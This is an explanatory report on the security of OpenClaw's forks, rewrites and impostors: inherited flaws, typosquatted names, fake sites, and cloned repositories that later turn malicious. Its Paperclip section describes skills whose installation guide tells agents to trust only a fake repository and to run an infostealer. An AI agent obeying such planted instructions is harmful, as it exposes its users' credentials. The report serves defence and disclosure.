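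| Vulnerable files in libraries copied into a project | Median of 677 days | He and colleagues |

The studies define a fix differently, so the table gives only a rough ranking. The medians also leave out flaws still unfixed when each study ended, so they understate how long users are exposed.

*The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2022) defines an orphan vulnerability as a flaw that survives in copied code after another project has found and fixed it. The researchers looked for a critical flaw in libpng, a library for reading images, and found that 63,441 projects still contained a potentially vulnerable file more than three years after the fix. Most of these were forks or dormant, so the researchers sent patches to 82 active, independent projects to test whether offering maintainers a ready-made fix would help. Within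 two weeks, seven had accepted the patch and one had moved to a newer version of libpng. Two declined and 72 did not reply.

Publicity seems to help fixes spread. Seven years after the discovery of Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, the same researchers found 3,156 projects with a fixed version of the affected file and 121 with a vulnerable one. Of those 121, 113 had been inactive since before the fix. Few of OpenClaw's hundreds of advisories are likely to get as much attention as Heartbleed did.

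### The evidence on OpenClaw's relatives

No published study appears to have measured how many of OpenClaw's known flaws remain in its forks, or how quickly the forks receive fixes. Research on other software suggests that delays are likely, but it gives no figures for agent frameworks.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test of what forks inherit. It ran 205 simulated attacks on OpenClaw and five commercial products based on it, including Tencent's QClaw and Moonshot AI's KimiClaw. All six had substantial weaknesses. With the same language model, attempts to spread to other machines succeeded in 67% of tests on KimiClaw and 8% on OpenClaw. A product built on OpenClaw can therefore be riskier than OpenClaw itself, although those percentages are consistent with only 12 tests per product, with eight successes on KimiClaw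 and one on OpenClaw. The study measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests and doesn't check for inherited flaws in the code.

For rewrites, the best evidence concerns similar mistakes across AI software in general. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, collected 688 repositories of software for training, running and connecting AI models, along with 251 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 18 projects. The same kinds of mistake recurred across projects. For example, 11 flaws in seven projects let an attacker choose a web address for the software to fetch, which can expose private services on the same network.

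The training tools LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift had the same security flaw without copied code. Both let users supply a file that modifies a model, and both loaded it without a check that would have stopped malicious content from running. The file passed through different code in each program, so a search for matching code could have missed the connection. Dong and colleagues built a tool that looks for the underlying mistake instead. In a test on 20 repositories, it found 24 real flaws but missed 45 others that the researchers knew about, so its count of flaws is a minimum.

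They also found that 36 of the 53 agent projects in their collection that began in February 2026 resembled OpenClaw. They did not test those 36 for OpenClaw's flaws, but they used one known flaw in OpenClaw's command approval to find three more in OpenClaw, one of them in its Discord connection. Running the same search on the rewrites would help show whether they share OpenClaw's flaws.

### Names that the fork no longer controls

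A fork also inherits references to outside services, and these can become unsafe even if the code has no bug. In January 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported such a case in Cursor, Windsurf, Google Antigravity and Trae, four code editors forked from Microsoft's VS Code. Koi, the security company that investigated the case, gives the details in *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*.

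VS Code recommends extensions from Microsoft's marketplace, such as one for PostgreSQL if that database is installed on the computer. Microsoft's licence bars other companies' editors from using the marketplace, so the forks use Open VSX, a separate registry run by the Eclipse Foundation. But they kept Microsoft's list of recommendations, and some of the extensions on it did not exist in Open VSX. Anyone could have published malware under the missing names, and the forks would have recommended it to their users.

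Koi registered six of the names itself and uploaded placeholders that did nothing and were described that way. More than 1,000 developers installed them anyway. A malicious extension could have read the users' source code, login keys and cloud credentials. Koi describes no theft and sells products that protect against this kind of attack, but the installations are good evidence that users trusted the recommendations.

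The vendors responded very differently:

- **Cursor** received the report on 24 November 2025 and fixed the problem by 1 December.
- **Google** received it on 23 November and twice closed it without a fix before accepting it on 26 November. It removed 13 recommendations a month later and marked the problem as fixed on 1 January.
- **Windsurf** never replied, according to Koi.

Koi's timeline does not include a report to Trae. The Eclipse Foundation checked the other names on the lists and removed contributors who were not official publishers. This protected users even if their editor's maker had done nothing.

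When the forks changed registries, nobody checked that each recommended extension name existed in the new registry and belonged to the same publisher. Merging every security fix from VS Code would not have solved this, because the list of recommendations was correct for Microsoft's own editor. Makers of agent forks need to make the same check if they change the registry that supplies plugins or skills.

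### Libraries that several projects share

Most programs also rely on dependencies, which are packages of other people's code that they download and run. A rewrite doesn't reuse the original program's code, but it adds its own dependencies, especially if it uses another programming language. nanobot, the short Python rewrite of OpenClaw, used LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs connect to many companies' language models in a single way.

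By late March 2026, nanobot's developers had removed the LiteLLM package after an advisory that someone had added malicious code to it, according to OSSInsight. An agent's dependencies usually run with the agent's own access, so malicious code in one may be able to read the agent's keys and files. A user could have read all of nanobot's own code without finding the problem.

Anyone who had already run a poisoned version would also have needed to replace their keys, but OSSInsight doesn't say whether any nanobot users had run one.

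*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that when a project does not fix the exact versions of its dependencies, different computers may download different versions, which gives attackers a chance to substitute a malicious package. Two people who install the same release at different times could therefore get different code and face different risks.

### When less code is safer

A fork or rewrite can also be safer than the original, most obviously if its makers leave out risky features. A quarter of OpenClaw's 470 advisories concerned its chat channels, which covered 15 services. An agent that connects only to Telegram cannot have a flaw in its Discord connection. Several of OpenClaw's own fixes worked the same way, by deleting the code that accepted changeable names.

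Lefeuvre and colleagues examined 1,040 pairings of a fork with a serious flaw and set aside more than 40% because at least one file changed by the fix was no longer in the fork. Those forks had probably escaped the flaw, although the researchers used this test only as a rule of thumb.

Short code is also easier to review, which is the main attraction of nanobot. OSSInsight thought one developer could read its 5,551-line core in an afternoon, and put the equivalent parts of OpenClaw at more than 270,000 lines. The saving is:

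1 − 5,551 / 270,000 ≈ 97.9%

OSSInsight accepted the developers' claim of 99% for the core, but on these figures the saving is closer to 98%. For 99% to be right, OpenClaw would need about 555,000 lines. The core also leaves out nanobot's chat channels, model connections, command-line interface and skills, which add more than 25,000 lines. With a total of about 30,000, the saving is:

1 − 30,000 / 270,000 ≈ 88.9%

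That is still a large reduction, but the full program is more than five times as long as the part someone could read in an afternoon. The omitted lines matter for security because they include the chat channels, where OpenClaw had many flaws. Neither total includes dependencies such as LiteLLM.

A program that uses little memory can still have a lot of code. OSSInsight counted more than 270,000 lines in ZeroClaw, the rewrite for cheap hardware, about as many as in OpenClaw.

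Having few published advisories is not a reliable reason to prefer a small project. It may have fewer flaws, or researchers may not have looked for them. Vulnerability databases can also list an inherited flaw under the parent's name only. Pan and colleagues found this with Neovim, whose users had to follow Vim's advisories to learn about flaws in their own editor.

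## Renames, look-alike names and rival official sites

A user can check a project's security record only after finding the right project, and most people look for it by name. Finding a project by name was harder than usual in early 2026. OpenClaw changed its name twice in three days, and other people put up sites under the names of two of its best-known rivals, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, before those projects had their own.

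### Typosquatting in package registries

Typosquatting means registering a name close to a known one so that users pick it by mistake. *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) explains that this works because a package manager, the program that downloads and installs packages, accepts any name the user types. If someone has registered the misspelt name, the user gets that person's code. The wrong name can come from the user, a tutorial, or a language model that has made up a plausible name. An agent that installs software by itself can act on an invented name without a person checking it.

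*ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) reports that package registries do little more than forbid duplicate names and restrict the characters in them. Everyone who types the same name therefore gets the same package, but they can't tell from the name who made it.

Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, showed how easily people install the wrong package. Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code* describes how he uploaded packages under 214 misleading names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registries for Python, JavaScript and Ruby. An algorithm generated 166 of the names by listing every possible typo of two chosen names, and Tschacher picked the other 48 by guessing how people misspell. Between early November 2015 and late January 2016, 17,289 computers ran his code a total of 45,334 times. About half of the confirmed installations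 had administrator rights, which let a program change almost anything on the machine. We can't calculate the chance of a mistake from these figures because we don't know how many people installed the real packages in those months.

Early defences looked for small differences in spelling. *SpellBound* (Taylor, Vaidya and colleagues, 2020), for example, counted the single-character changes that turn one name into another. npm and PyPI now use similar comparisons, but attackers can also reverse the word order (nmap-python for python-nmap), choose a related word (bzip for bz2file) or imitate the publisher (facebook-llama for Meta's real account, meta-llama). This last tactic is especially relevant to agent frameworks because a GitHub address consists of an owner and a project name, and any number of owners can use the same project name.

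These attacks are still common. Jiang and colleagues built ConfuGuard, a system that detects them in six registries. In its first three months of use, analysts at a security company confirmed that 301 of the packages it flagged were real attacks.

The researchers also examined 240 malicious npm packages with confusing names. Most contained malware from the first day, but 32 of them (13.3%) were harmless for at least five days. A clean first version is therefore weak evidence that a look-alike is safe. The sample contains only malicious packages, so the 13.3% is not the chance that a harmless look-alike will turn malicious.

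A similar name doesn't prove deception either. Jiang and colleagues reviewed 601 packages that had suspicious names but no known malware. They judged 464 (77%) not deceptive and suspected the other 137 were meant for a future attack, though they had seen no attack and relied on details such as descriptions, maintainers and version histories. *AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that many near-identical packages are legitimate forks.

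Both groups reduce false alarms by checking more than the name. ConfuGuard's developers report that it cut the false-positive rate from 77% to 13%, although *AgentGuard* gives figures of 80% and 28% for the same system. But ConfuGuard treats a near-complete copy without malicious changes as a probable harmless fork, and *AgentGuard* assumes that an impostor's code will differ from the original, so an impostor who publishes an exact copy and waits would pass both tests. Other signs, such as the age of the package, might still raise suspicion. In January 2026, someone published an exact copy of Clawdbot on GitHub.

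### From Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw

OpenClaw's first name, Clawdbot, sounded like Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic sent Steinberger "a polite email asking for a name change", according to It's FOSS's *What is this Clawdbot, Err Moltbot, Everyone's Screaming About?*. The project's community then chose Moltbot after a 5 a.m. vote on Discord.

To rename the project, Steinberger had to give up account names that people already trusted. Once an owner releases a name on GitHub or X, someone else can claim it. Malwarebytes' *Clawdbot’s rename to Moltbot sparks impersonation campaign* (2026) reports that attackers were watching and took the old names on both sites within seconds. Steinberger wrote that he had "messed up the GitHub rename" and that "crypto shills" had taken the name on X. Malwarebytes says the lost GitHub name was the project's, but It's FOSS says it was Steinberger's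 own and that he made the mistake in a panic after losing the X name. He soon regained the GitHub name, and Malwarebytes reports that the project got both names back.

Okoth (2026), in *ClawdBot Creator Disowns Crypto After Scammers Hijack AI Project Rebrand*, reported on 27 January that the new owners of the old accounts had promoted cryptocurrency tokens to the accounts' audience and claimed that Steinberger was involved. Steinberger publicly denied any connection with them.

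People who relied on the account name had no reason to notice a problem, because the name stayed the same when its owner changed. A social media account shows no warning like SSH's when that happens.

Steinberger changed the name again two days later, to OpenClaw. He told TechCrunch that this time he had someone research trademarks for the name and asked OpenAI for permission (*OpenClaw’s AI assistants are now building their own social network*). These steps reduced the risk of another legal complaint, but users who had just learned to look for Moltbot now had to accept a third name.

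Scammers kept using both the old name and the new one. PCrisk's *How to avoid getting scammed by fake "Clawdbot ($CLAWD)" websites* warns of sites that promote a token under the project's abandoned name. The Block's *OpenClaw's rise draws phishing campaign targeting developers' crypto wallets* describes a campaign using the name OpenClaw, which the security company OX Security found in March. The attackers created fake GitHub accounts, tagged dozens of developers and told them they had been selected to receive $5,000 in "CLAW" tokens. They then used a near-identical copy of OpenClaw's website to ask the developers to connect their cryptocurrency wallets, which would have let the attackers empty them.

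Steinberger advised treating any cryptocurrency offer that mentions OpenClaw as fraud. This is a better defence than comparing web addresses, because it works even if the fake site looks perfect. PicoClaw's makers have a similar rule. Their project page, reproduced in 0xkoji's *A Quick Look at Claw-Family*, states that PicoClaw has no official token and that all claims to the contrary are scams.

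### A copy with clean code

Within days of the first renaming, someone had also set up a convincing imitation of the whole project. Malwarebytes found three look-alike domains, based on the names Moltbot, Clawdbot and "Clawbot", and a copied repository called clawbot. A polished website offered downloads, tutorials and answers to common questions. Its makers borrowed the real project's reputation in several ways:

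- In the metadata that search engines read, they named Steinberger as the author and linked to his real profiles.
- They advertised more than 61,500 GitHub stars, which belonged to the real project. The copied repository had almost none.
- They linked "View on GitHub" to the copy, but other links led to the real documentation and genuine downloads.
- They warned visitors about scams involving fake cryptocurrency tokens.

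Stefan Dasic, who investigated the site for Malwarebytes, then examined the copied code without running it. He found no malware, credential theft or suspicious network activity, and the program did the same things as the original.

Malwarebytes interprets this as preparation for a later attack, in which the copy's owner would send a malicious update to people who had already installed it and given it their keys. The false claim of authorship and the borrowed star count are good evidence of deception but don't establish its purpose, which might also have been to attract search traffic or sell the domains. Malwarebytes sells protection against such sites and had reported no attack through this one by 29 January.

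The copy put users at risk whatever the motive behind it. Anyone who installed it would have had a working assistant, but every update would have come from a stranger who could change the code at any time. Other copied repositories did become malicious later.

Neither reading the code nor following a link to the genuine documentation would have exposed the imitation. A copy was not suspicious in itself, since people often copy OpenClaw, and its repository had about 81,000 forks by 26 August, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). A visitor could have compared the advertised star count with the one on the copy's GitHub page, though Malwarebytes noted that the copy's count was rising. The most reliable check was the name of the repository's owner, but the official owner's name had just changed.

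Malwarebytes advises users to be more careful while a project is changing its name. It tells maintainers to plan account changes and to register likely look-alike domains before they announce the new name.

### Websites that appeared before the official one

Gavriel Cohen launched NanoClaw in early February 2026 with a GitHub repository and no website. Search Engine Journal's *NanoClaw Creator Loses SEO Battle To Impostor Website* reports that around 8 February, someone registered a domain with the project's exact name and filled it with text from the repository. Cohen learned of the site when people complained to him about errors on it.

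He built a real website, linked to it from the repository, submitted it to Google and filed takedown notices. On 5 March, almost four weeks after the impostor registered the domain, the fake site was still Google's first result for "NanoClaw", and the real one did not appear in the first several pages. Users also found the fake site near the top of the results on DuckDuckGo, Bing and Brave. Search Engine Journal suggests that search engines ranked the fake site higher partly because they had found it first.

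The site contained false information about the project, but Search Engine Journal reports no malware on it. Cohen still called it "a live, active security risk", because its owner could add a harmful download at any time.

A link to the right code is weak evidence that a site is official, because anyone can link to a genuine repository. Golaszewski, who maintains libgpiod, a Linux library for controlling hardware pins, found an unfamiliar website under his project's name that sent visitors to his real GitHub page. The domain was two months old, and its owner had taken care to stay anonymous. The site was harmless as far as he could see, but its owner could change where it sent visitors at any time.

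A link from the repository to the website is better evidence, because an impostor can't normally edit someone else's repository. NanoClaw users who started at the GitHub page could find Cohen's site this way, but those who started with a search engine couldn't be sure they had the right GitHub page.

Other look-alike sites did spread malware. Hackread's *Trojanized Gemini and Claude Installers Target Developers Via SEO Poisoning* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company EclecticIQ traced to early March and reported on 21 May. One attacker copied the official documentation of Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, two coding agents, and pushed the fake pages to the top of Google's results. The fake Gemini page gave visitors an installation command to paste in. Another group paid for a top position. 404 Media's *A Top Google Search Result for Claude Plugins Was Planted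 by Hackers* found that the link led to a site that had recently contained malicious code, apparently meant to steal credentials.

Users reached these pages by typing the correctly spelled name into a search engine, which returned the wrong address.

### The ZeroClaw dispute

ZeroClaw's developers created their current GitHub repository on 13 February 2026. By 16 February it had 4,498 stars and 456 forks, according to Ecosyste.ms' *zeroclaw-labs/zeroclaw* (2026), which lists no website for the project at that point.

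On 19 February, ZeroClaw Labs (2026), as the developers call themselves, warned users about the domain zeroclaw.org, which led to a fork owned by an account named openagen. They accused both the site and the fork of impersonating their project. They had not yet launched their own website, so they told users to trust only their repository and listed social media accounts. They later updated the notice to add zeroclaw.net to the warning and announce an official site, zeroclawlabs.ai, which opened on 21 February.

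The project's warning gives only one side, and openagen does not appear to have published its own account, so it is hard to judge whether the fork's owner meant to deceive anyone. The warning reports no malware or theft. A fork on GitHub keeps the original project's name unless the user changes it, so the name alone is weak evidence of deception. Pointing a domain at the fork takes more deliberate effort and makes an innocent explanation less likely, although an enthusiast might do that too.

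A newcomer in mid-February would have found it difficult to tell the "zeroclaw-labs" and "openagen" repositories apart. Only openagen's had a website with the project's exact name. That site and openagen's fork linked to each other, but this shows at most that the same people control both.

People who fork ZeroClaw copy the project's warning along with the code, so the warning does not solve this problem. Forks with one star or none include the statement "This is the only official ZeroClaw repository", followed by the official address. Most of these copies are harmless, and a careful reader will notice that the address belongs to a different page. But the notice also says "Use only this repository", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean the fork. A dishonest copier could also replace the official address with their own.

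The notice therefore can't authenticate the page it appears on. It helps a reader who has already reached the official repository by a reliable route and wants to know which other sites to avoid.

Even small differences between copies are hard to interpret. In a fork of a newer version, ZeroClaw Labs no longer mentions openagen and gives a security contact at zeroclaw.dev, a domain absent from the February notices. The address is probably genuine, but a reader who sees only the fork can't tell whether the project or the fork's owner changed it.

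### The fake ClawHub tool

A skill on ClawHub imitated the registry itself. The security company Snyk found the skill, named clawhub, on 2 February 2026 and described it in *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*. The skill's publisher presented it as the official command-line tool for managing skills and promised better performance. ClawHub had recorded 7,743 downloads of it.

The instructions told users to install a second program from outside the registry, and that program was malware. On Windows it was probably an infostealer. Snyk advised everyone who had followed the instructions to assume their computer was compromised. The number of victims is unknown, because a person could download the skill without following the instructions. How long the skill was available is also unknown, because Snyk doesn't report when it first appeared.

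ClawHub removed the skill on 3 February. Later that day, Snyk found a new version called clawdhub1, which already had nearly 100 installations. It was still available when Snyk published its warning on 4 February. Snyk lists only one ClawHub account for the two skills, so the registry apparently removed the first without stopping its publisher.

ClawHub's automatic scan examined the skill's own files, but the malicious program was elsewhere. The name should have been easier to catch. A registry can reserve its own name so that no one else can publish a tool under it. It can also compare new names with those it has just removed. "Clawdhub1" is "clawhub" with two added characters, and ConfuGuard treats a name that close to a popular package's name as suspicious. The added "d" also recalls Clawdbot, a name the project had dropped a week earlier but many users still knew.

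### Copying code and using a name

The open licences of most agent frameworks allow people to copy the software but don't give them the right to present their copy as the original. The use of a project's name is mainly a matter of trademark law, which protects the names and logos customers use to recognise who made a product.

ZeroClaw Labs' *ZeroClaw Trademark Policy* (2026) allows people to copy the code, call the result "a fork of ZeroClaw" and link to the official repository, but not to use "ZeroClaw" as the fork's main name or suggest that the project endorses the fork. The policy lists openagen's fork as unauthorised.

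This policy is the project's own statement of its rights, and it mentions no trademark registration. ZeroClaw Labs published it on 19 February, the same day as the warning, so openagen's fork already existed when it appeared. Taken literally, the ban on using the name would also cover many ordinary forks, which keep the name "zeroclaw" because GitHub fills it in. Users therefore can't tell honest forks from dishonest ones by checking whether they follow the policy.

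The cases also differ in whether anyone misled users about who had made the software:

| Case | Was the code copied? | Claim about who made it | Malware reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clawdbot and Anthropic's Claude | No | No false claim; Anthropic objected to the name | No |
| "Clawbot" website and repository | Yes, from Clawdbot | Falsely named Steinberger as the author | No |
| openagen's fork of ZeroClaw | Yes | Posed as the official project, according to ZeroClaw Labs | No |
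| Fake NanoClaw website | No, only text from the project page | Visitors took it for Cohen's site | No |
| "clawhub" skill | No | Falsely presented as the registry's official tool | Yes |

The only one of these five known to contain malware copied the name of the tool it imitated, but not its code. Licences and code comparisons are therefore of limited help in finding dangerous look-alikes.

Similar names are also normal among projects related to OpenClaw. The 16 projects in 0xkoji's list belong to 16 different GitHub accounts, and 14 of the projects have "claw" in their names. NullClaw's makers adapted ZeroClaw's slogan, "Zero overhead. Zero compromise.", by replacing "zero" with "null". But NullClaw has its own website and repository and is written in a different programming language, and its makers don't claim to be anyone else. A program that searches for related names might well flag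 it as an imitation of ZeroClaw anyway.

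## Copied repositories that turn malicious

The January copy of Clawdbot contained no malware when Malwarebytes examined it, and its owner's plans remained unclear. Other people have carried out the kind of attack Malwarebytes feared. They copied a working project, left the copy harmless for a few days or weeks, and then added code that steals passwords and keys. Some attackers instead added the malware before they published the copy.

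### Why a working copy is convincing

A copy of an open-source program works as well as the original because the code is the same. Users who test the copy find that it does what they want, and those who read the code see competent work. If the attacker hasn't added malicious code yet, even an expert who reviews the whole repository will find nothing wrong.

A copied repository's history can look genuine too. Git, the program most developers use to record changes, stores a project's history inside the repository, along with each contributor's name and email address. Anyone who copies the repository can copy this history, and GitHub then links the names to real profiles. Orchid Files' *I discovered a large-scale malware distribution campaign on GitHub* suggests that attackers keep the history so that visitors can open the profiles and see that the accounts aren't new.

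Orchid, the researcher behind that investigation, had noticed a copy of their own project in search results. VPN Central's *Hackers Used 10,000 Fake GitHub Repositories to Spread Trojan Malware* reports that the copy had the same name, description, history and contributors. Its owner had changed only the README, the page visitors see first, to add a link to an infected archive. *Cloned, Loaded, and Stolen* (Fielenbach, 2026) describes 109 fake repositories. VPN Central's *109 fake GitHub repositories spread SmartLoader and StealC malware* reports that their owners also kept most of the original source code and changed the download instructions.

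Some contributors are real people whom the attacker has recruited. In March 2026, the security company Netskope examined a repository that offered an easy way to run OpenClaw in Docker, a system for running programs in containers. One listed contributor was a developer whose own project had 568 stars. The repository's owner had invited this developer to help before the repository became public, and the developer had supplied working code, possibly in good faith.

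Other attackers use fake contributors. Straiker, which also sells security products, describes a malicious copy of a tool server that connects AI assistants to data from the Oura health ring. The attackers created at least five fake GitHub accounts to fork the project and pose as contributors. They spent months building this network, according to Security Affairs' *SmartLoader hackers clone Oura MCP project to spread StealC malware*, and got the copy into registries of tool servers.

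Most copies are still harmless. In August 2026, mrveiss compared every repository named book-to-skill with the popular original, which turns books into skills, and found one malicious copy (*The one you reported is gone. This one is still up*, 2026). Of the 90 others, only one contained an archive, and its contents were harmless.

### The Paperclip campaign

Paperclip is a popular tool for coordinating AI agents. In July 2026, an attacker copied it and used the copy's skills to spread an infostealer through skills.sh, a public skill registry run by the company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign almost day by day:

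| Date | Event | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker registered a look-alike domain, created the GitHub organisation "getpaperclipai" (the real one is "paperclipai") and uploaded a full copy of the source code | Clean |
| 5 July | The copy's skills began to collect installs on skills.sh, where one already had 2,264 | Clean |
| 6 July | The attacker added malicious code to the copied server program | Clean |
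| 11 July | The attacker added a malicious installation guide in seven places | Malicious |
| 30 July | The attacker added malware that started when someone installed the copied program | Malicious |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories | Removed |

The main skill files still described ordinary tasks after 11 July. The harmful instructions were in the separate guide, which an agent opened when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The attacker claimed there that the copied repository was the only supported source and warned agents against the genuine npm package. Some of the skills also referred to one another, so an agent could reach the guide from a skill that contained nothing harmful.

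An agent that followed the guide ran a program that searched for credentials in 127 places on a Mac or Linux computer, or 108 on Windows. The program looked for login keys for other machines, cloud accounts, package registries and databases, as well as the settings of AI coding tools, and sent whatever it found to the attacker.

Someone who read every skill file on 5 July would have found nothing malicious, because the files were identical to Paperclip's own. The skills stayed clean on skills.sh for six days and were malicious for the next 22. People who installed them in those first six days were at risk only if they later updated them or ran the copied server. Their installs may still have helped the attacker by making the skills look established. The skills reached eighth place on the registry's trending list on 11 July, the day they became malicious.

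The impostor published every version under the same listing, so trust on first use gave no protection.

### What the 1.7 million installs mean

By the time Zenity found the skills, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family. That total is the sum of the install counts for several skills, many from the same repository. Zenity warns that the installs do not represent unique users and that it does not know how many people the attacker harmed.

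The figures for 11 July give an idea of how much this matters. The leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six skills together had 46,600, so the average was:

46,600 / 6 ≈ 7,767

The six counters must therefore have been almost equal. This is what we would expect if most people installed the whole set, which added one to every counter. If that was still true three weeks later, the number of times someone installed the set was closer to:

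1,700,000 / 6 ≈ 283,000

Zenity's screenshots support this estimate, showing counters near 300,000 for several of the skills. The estimate may include many repeat installs, so it is not a count of people.

Installing a skill also did not lead to a stolen key unless the agent opened the guide and followed it, or the user ran the copied program. Zenity therefore recommends treating a computer as compromised if the malware ran on it, and investigating otherwise.

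The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that Zenity sells security for agents and used the case to promote a free tool for testing skills. But the main finding doesn't depend on Zenity alone, because other researchers had already reported two packages that sent stolen data to the same domain.

### The same attacker on PyPI

On 13 July, two days after altering the skills, the attacker published the package browser-use-headless on PyPI. It imitated Browser Use, which lets agents operate a web browser. According to Zenity, researchers spotted the malware in under two hours. On 20 July, the attacker tried again with paperclip-ai, which researchers spotted in under an hour.

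*MAL-2026-10484* (2026) is the entry for browser-use-headless in OSV, a public database of malicious packages and software flaws. It credits the discovery to Amazon's scanning service and an independent researcher, and records that the attacker quickly tested whether stolen credentials worked. OSV's entry for paperclip-ai, reproduced in Hacktron's *paperclip-ai @0.1.1* (2026), assigns that package to the same campaign.

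Zenity found the altered skills on 1 August, 21 days after the attacker changed them. That was more than 250 times as long as the slower of the two discoveries on PyPI took. The attacker, month and purpose were the same in each case, so a difference in the attacker's ability can't explain the gap.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to skills.sh. The PyPI packages contained the infostealer in their own code, while the skills, like the fake ClawHub tool, contained only instructions for fetching it, which are harder for a scanner to catch. Researchers have also watched package registries for much longer. Apiiro's *Over 100,000 Infected Repos Found on GitHub* (2024) suggested that this scrutiny was one reason attackers were moving from PyPI to GitHub.

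Despite quick detection, PyPI recorded downloads of both packages until 26 July, 13 days after the report on browser-use-headless. Zenity doesn't say who downloaded them, and some of the downloads may have come from researchers or automated systems.

The attacker put more effort into paperclip-ai than into the earlier package, and published decoy source code for it on GitHub. That code was harmless, but the repository's automated publishing process sent PyPI a different file, which the attacker had uploaded by hand.

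The upload still passed an automated identity check, in which GitHub confirms to PyPI which repository's process is sending a file. The file did come from that repository, but PyPI had not established that it was built from the public source code. A careful user could therefore have read all the public code, confirmed that the package came from the same repository, and still installed an infostealer.

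OSV's *MAL-2026-6947* (2026) describes a group of fake Paperclip server-maintenance add-ons that another account had published on npm by 7 July.

### How long other copies stayed clean

In the best-known earlier case, Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, offered a tool server on GitHub so that agents could send messages through its service. Postmark had never published the server on npm, so its name was free there. A developer copied the code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp.

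Koi counted 15 versions of the tool that did only what they were supposed to do. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line of code that sent them a copy of every email an agent sent through the tool. Such emails can contain invoices, internal documents and password resets. The intended recipient still got each message, so the agent had no reason to report a problem.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the altered version on 17 September. The package was therefore clean for about two days, whereas Koi describes a tool that may be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious. Two days is also shorter than the five-day minimum in Jiang and colleagues' count of delayed attacks.

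The dates also offer some evidence about the developer's motive. Koi wondered whether an honest person had run into money trouble or accepted a bribe, because the account used a real name and had a long list of legitimate projects. Postmark believes that the developer built trust on purpose. Fifteen versions in two days fit Postmark's explanation better, although the developer could also have been fixing small mistakes in a new package. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm.

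Koi estimated the damage from 1,500 downloads a week. It assumed that a fifth of these were in active use, which gave 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

300 × 10 = 3,000 emails a day

300 × 50 = 15,000 emails a day

Koi admits that its estimate of the number of victims is guesswork. The Hacker News reports that the package was downloaded 1,643 times in total, and automated systems that fetch each new version may account for many of those downloads, so the real number of victims could be much lower. Deleting the package from npm didn't protect them, because the copies on their computers continued to forward their email.

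The OpenClaw Docker repository that Netskope examined stayed clean for longer. Its owner made the last ordinary change on 7 February 2026 and added a folder of malware 15 days later, with a note that mentioned only an update to the README. Netskope reported the repository to GitHub 26 days after that, on 20 March.

After this copy became malicious, the installation commands on its page still installed the genuine OpenClaw, and only the prominent download buttons led to malware. One user could have installed OpenClaw safely with the commands and recommended the page to another, who then clicked a download button.

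The malware sent the victim's location and a screenshot to a server in Frankfurt. Netskope could not confirm what came next, but other security companies had seen similar programs install infostealers.

### Copies that were never clean

An attack can work even if the copy is malicious from the start, as long as enough people download it before anyone checks it. The attackers in Apiiro's 2024 investigation copied hundreds of small projects, mostly bots for social media and games, added malware that stole passwords and browser data, and uploaded the copies under the original names. They then used automated accounts to fork each copy thousands of times. Apiiro detected more than 100,000 infected repositories and estimated that the total, including those GitHub had already removed, was in the millions.

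GitHub deleted most of the malicious copies within hours because it recognised the automation. About 1% survived, which Apiiro put in the thousands, especially those the attackers had uploaded by hand. A GitHub spokesperson said in Dark Reading's *Millions of Malicious Repositories Flood GitHub* that the site used manual reviews and machine learning, and hosted more than 420 million repositories. Even 100,000 infected copies would be about one in 4,200 of those repositories.

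Huntress' *Malware, from the Outside!* describes a set of fake OpenClaw installers that used just a few repositories. One belonged to a GitHub organisation called openclaw-installer and was available from 2 to 10 February 2026. It contained mostly genuine code from moltworker, a project by the internet company Cloudflare, but the program that visitors downloaded was unrelated to that code.

On Windows, it installed several infostealers and GhostSocks, which routes an attacker's internet traffic through the victim's computer. This helps the attacker use stolen passwords, because a login from the victim's connection looks less suspicious to a bank or email provider. Mac users got a different infostealer.

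As with paperclip-ai, reading the source code would not have helped. Huntress advises users not to assume that a download on a GitHub page has any connection to the code on the same page.

A user could have noticed some warning signs. The account behind the Windows installer was created in September 2025 but had no public activity until 30 January. It then posted an advertisement for another repository on OpenClaw's project page, where a member of OpenClaw's team closed it as spam. The Mac instructions also sent users to an unrelated account, which Huntress considered a major red flag. Newcomers in a hurry to try OpenClaw were unlikely to check any of this. Intel 471, another security company, lists that urgency as one reason such fakes succeed.

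### How users reached the copies

In the cases where researchers know how people arrived, a search engine or registry had usually shown them the copy.

In the case Huntress investigated, the infected user had searched Bing for "OpenClaw Windows", and the top AI-generated suggestion linked to the fake installer. Huntress had seen attackers manipulate AI answers before, but these attackers had apparently only put the malware on GitHub. The repository was only a few days old, so it had no record of safe use when Bing recommended it.

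Attackers also copy new projects, and Orchid suggests they do so because a new repository can quickly reach the top of the results for a rare search term. The owner of the fake Docker repository added topic labels such as "openclaw" and "ai-agents" to attract people browsing GitHub, and used throwaway accounts to add stars and forks. Paperclip's impostor appeared on the trending list on skills.sh.

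The attackers in Apiiro's case advertised on forums and the chat service Discord. They chose little-known projects, perhaps because users of an obscure bot are less likely to recognise the real author's name.

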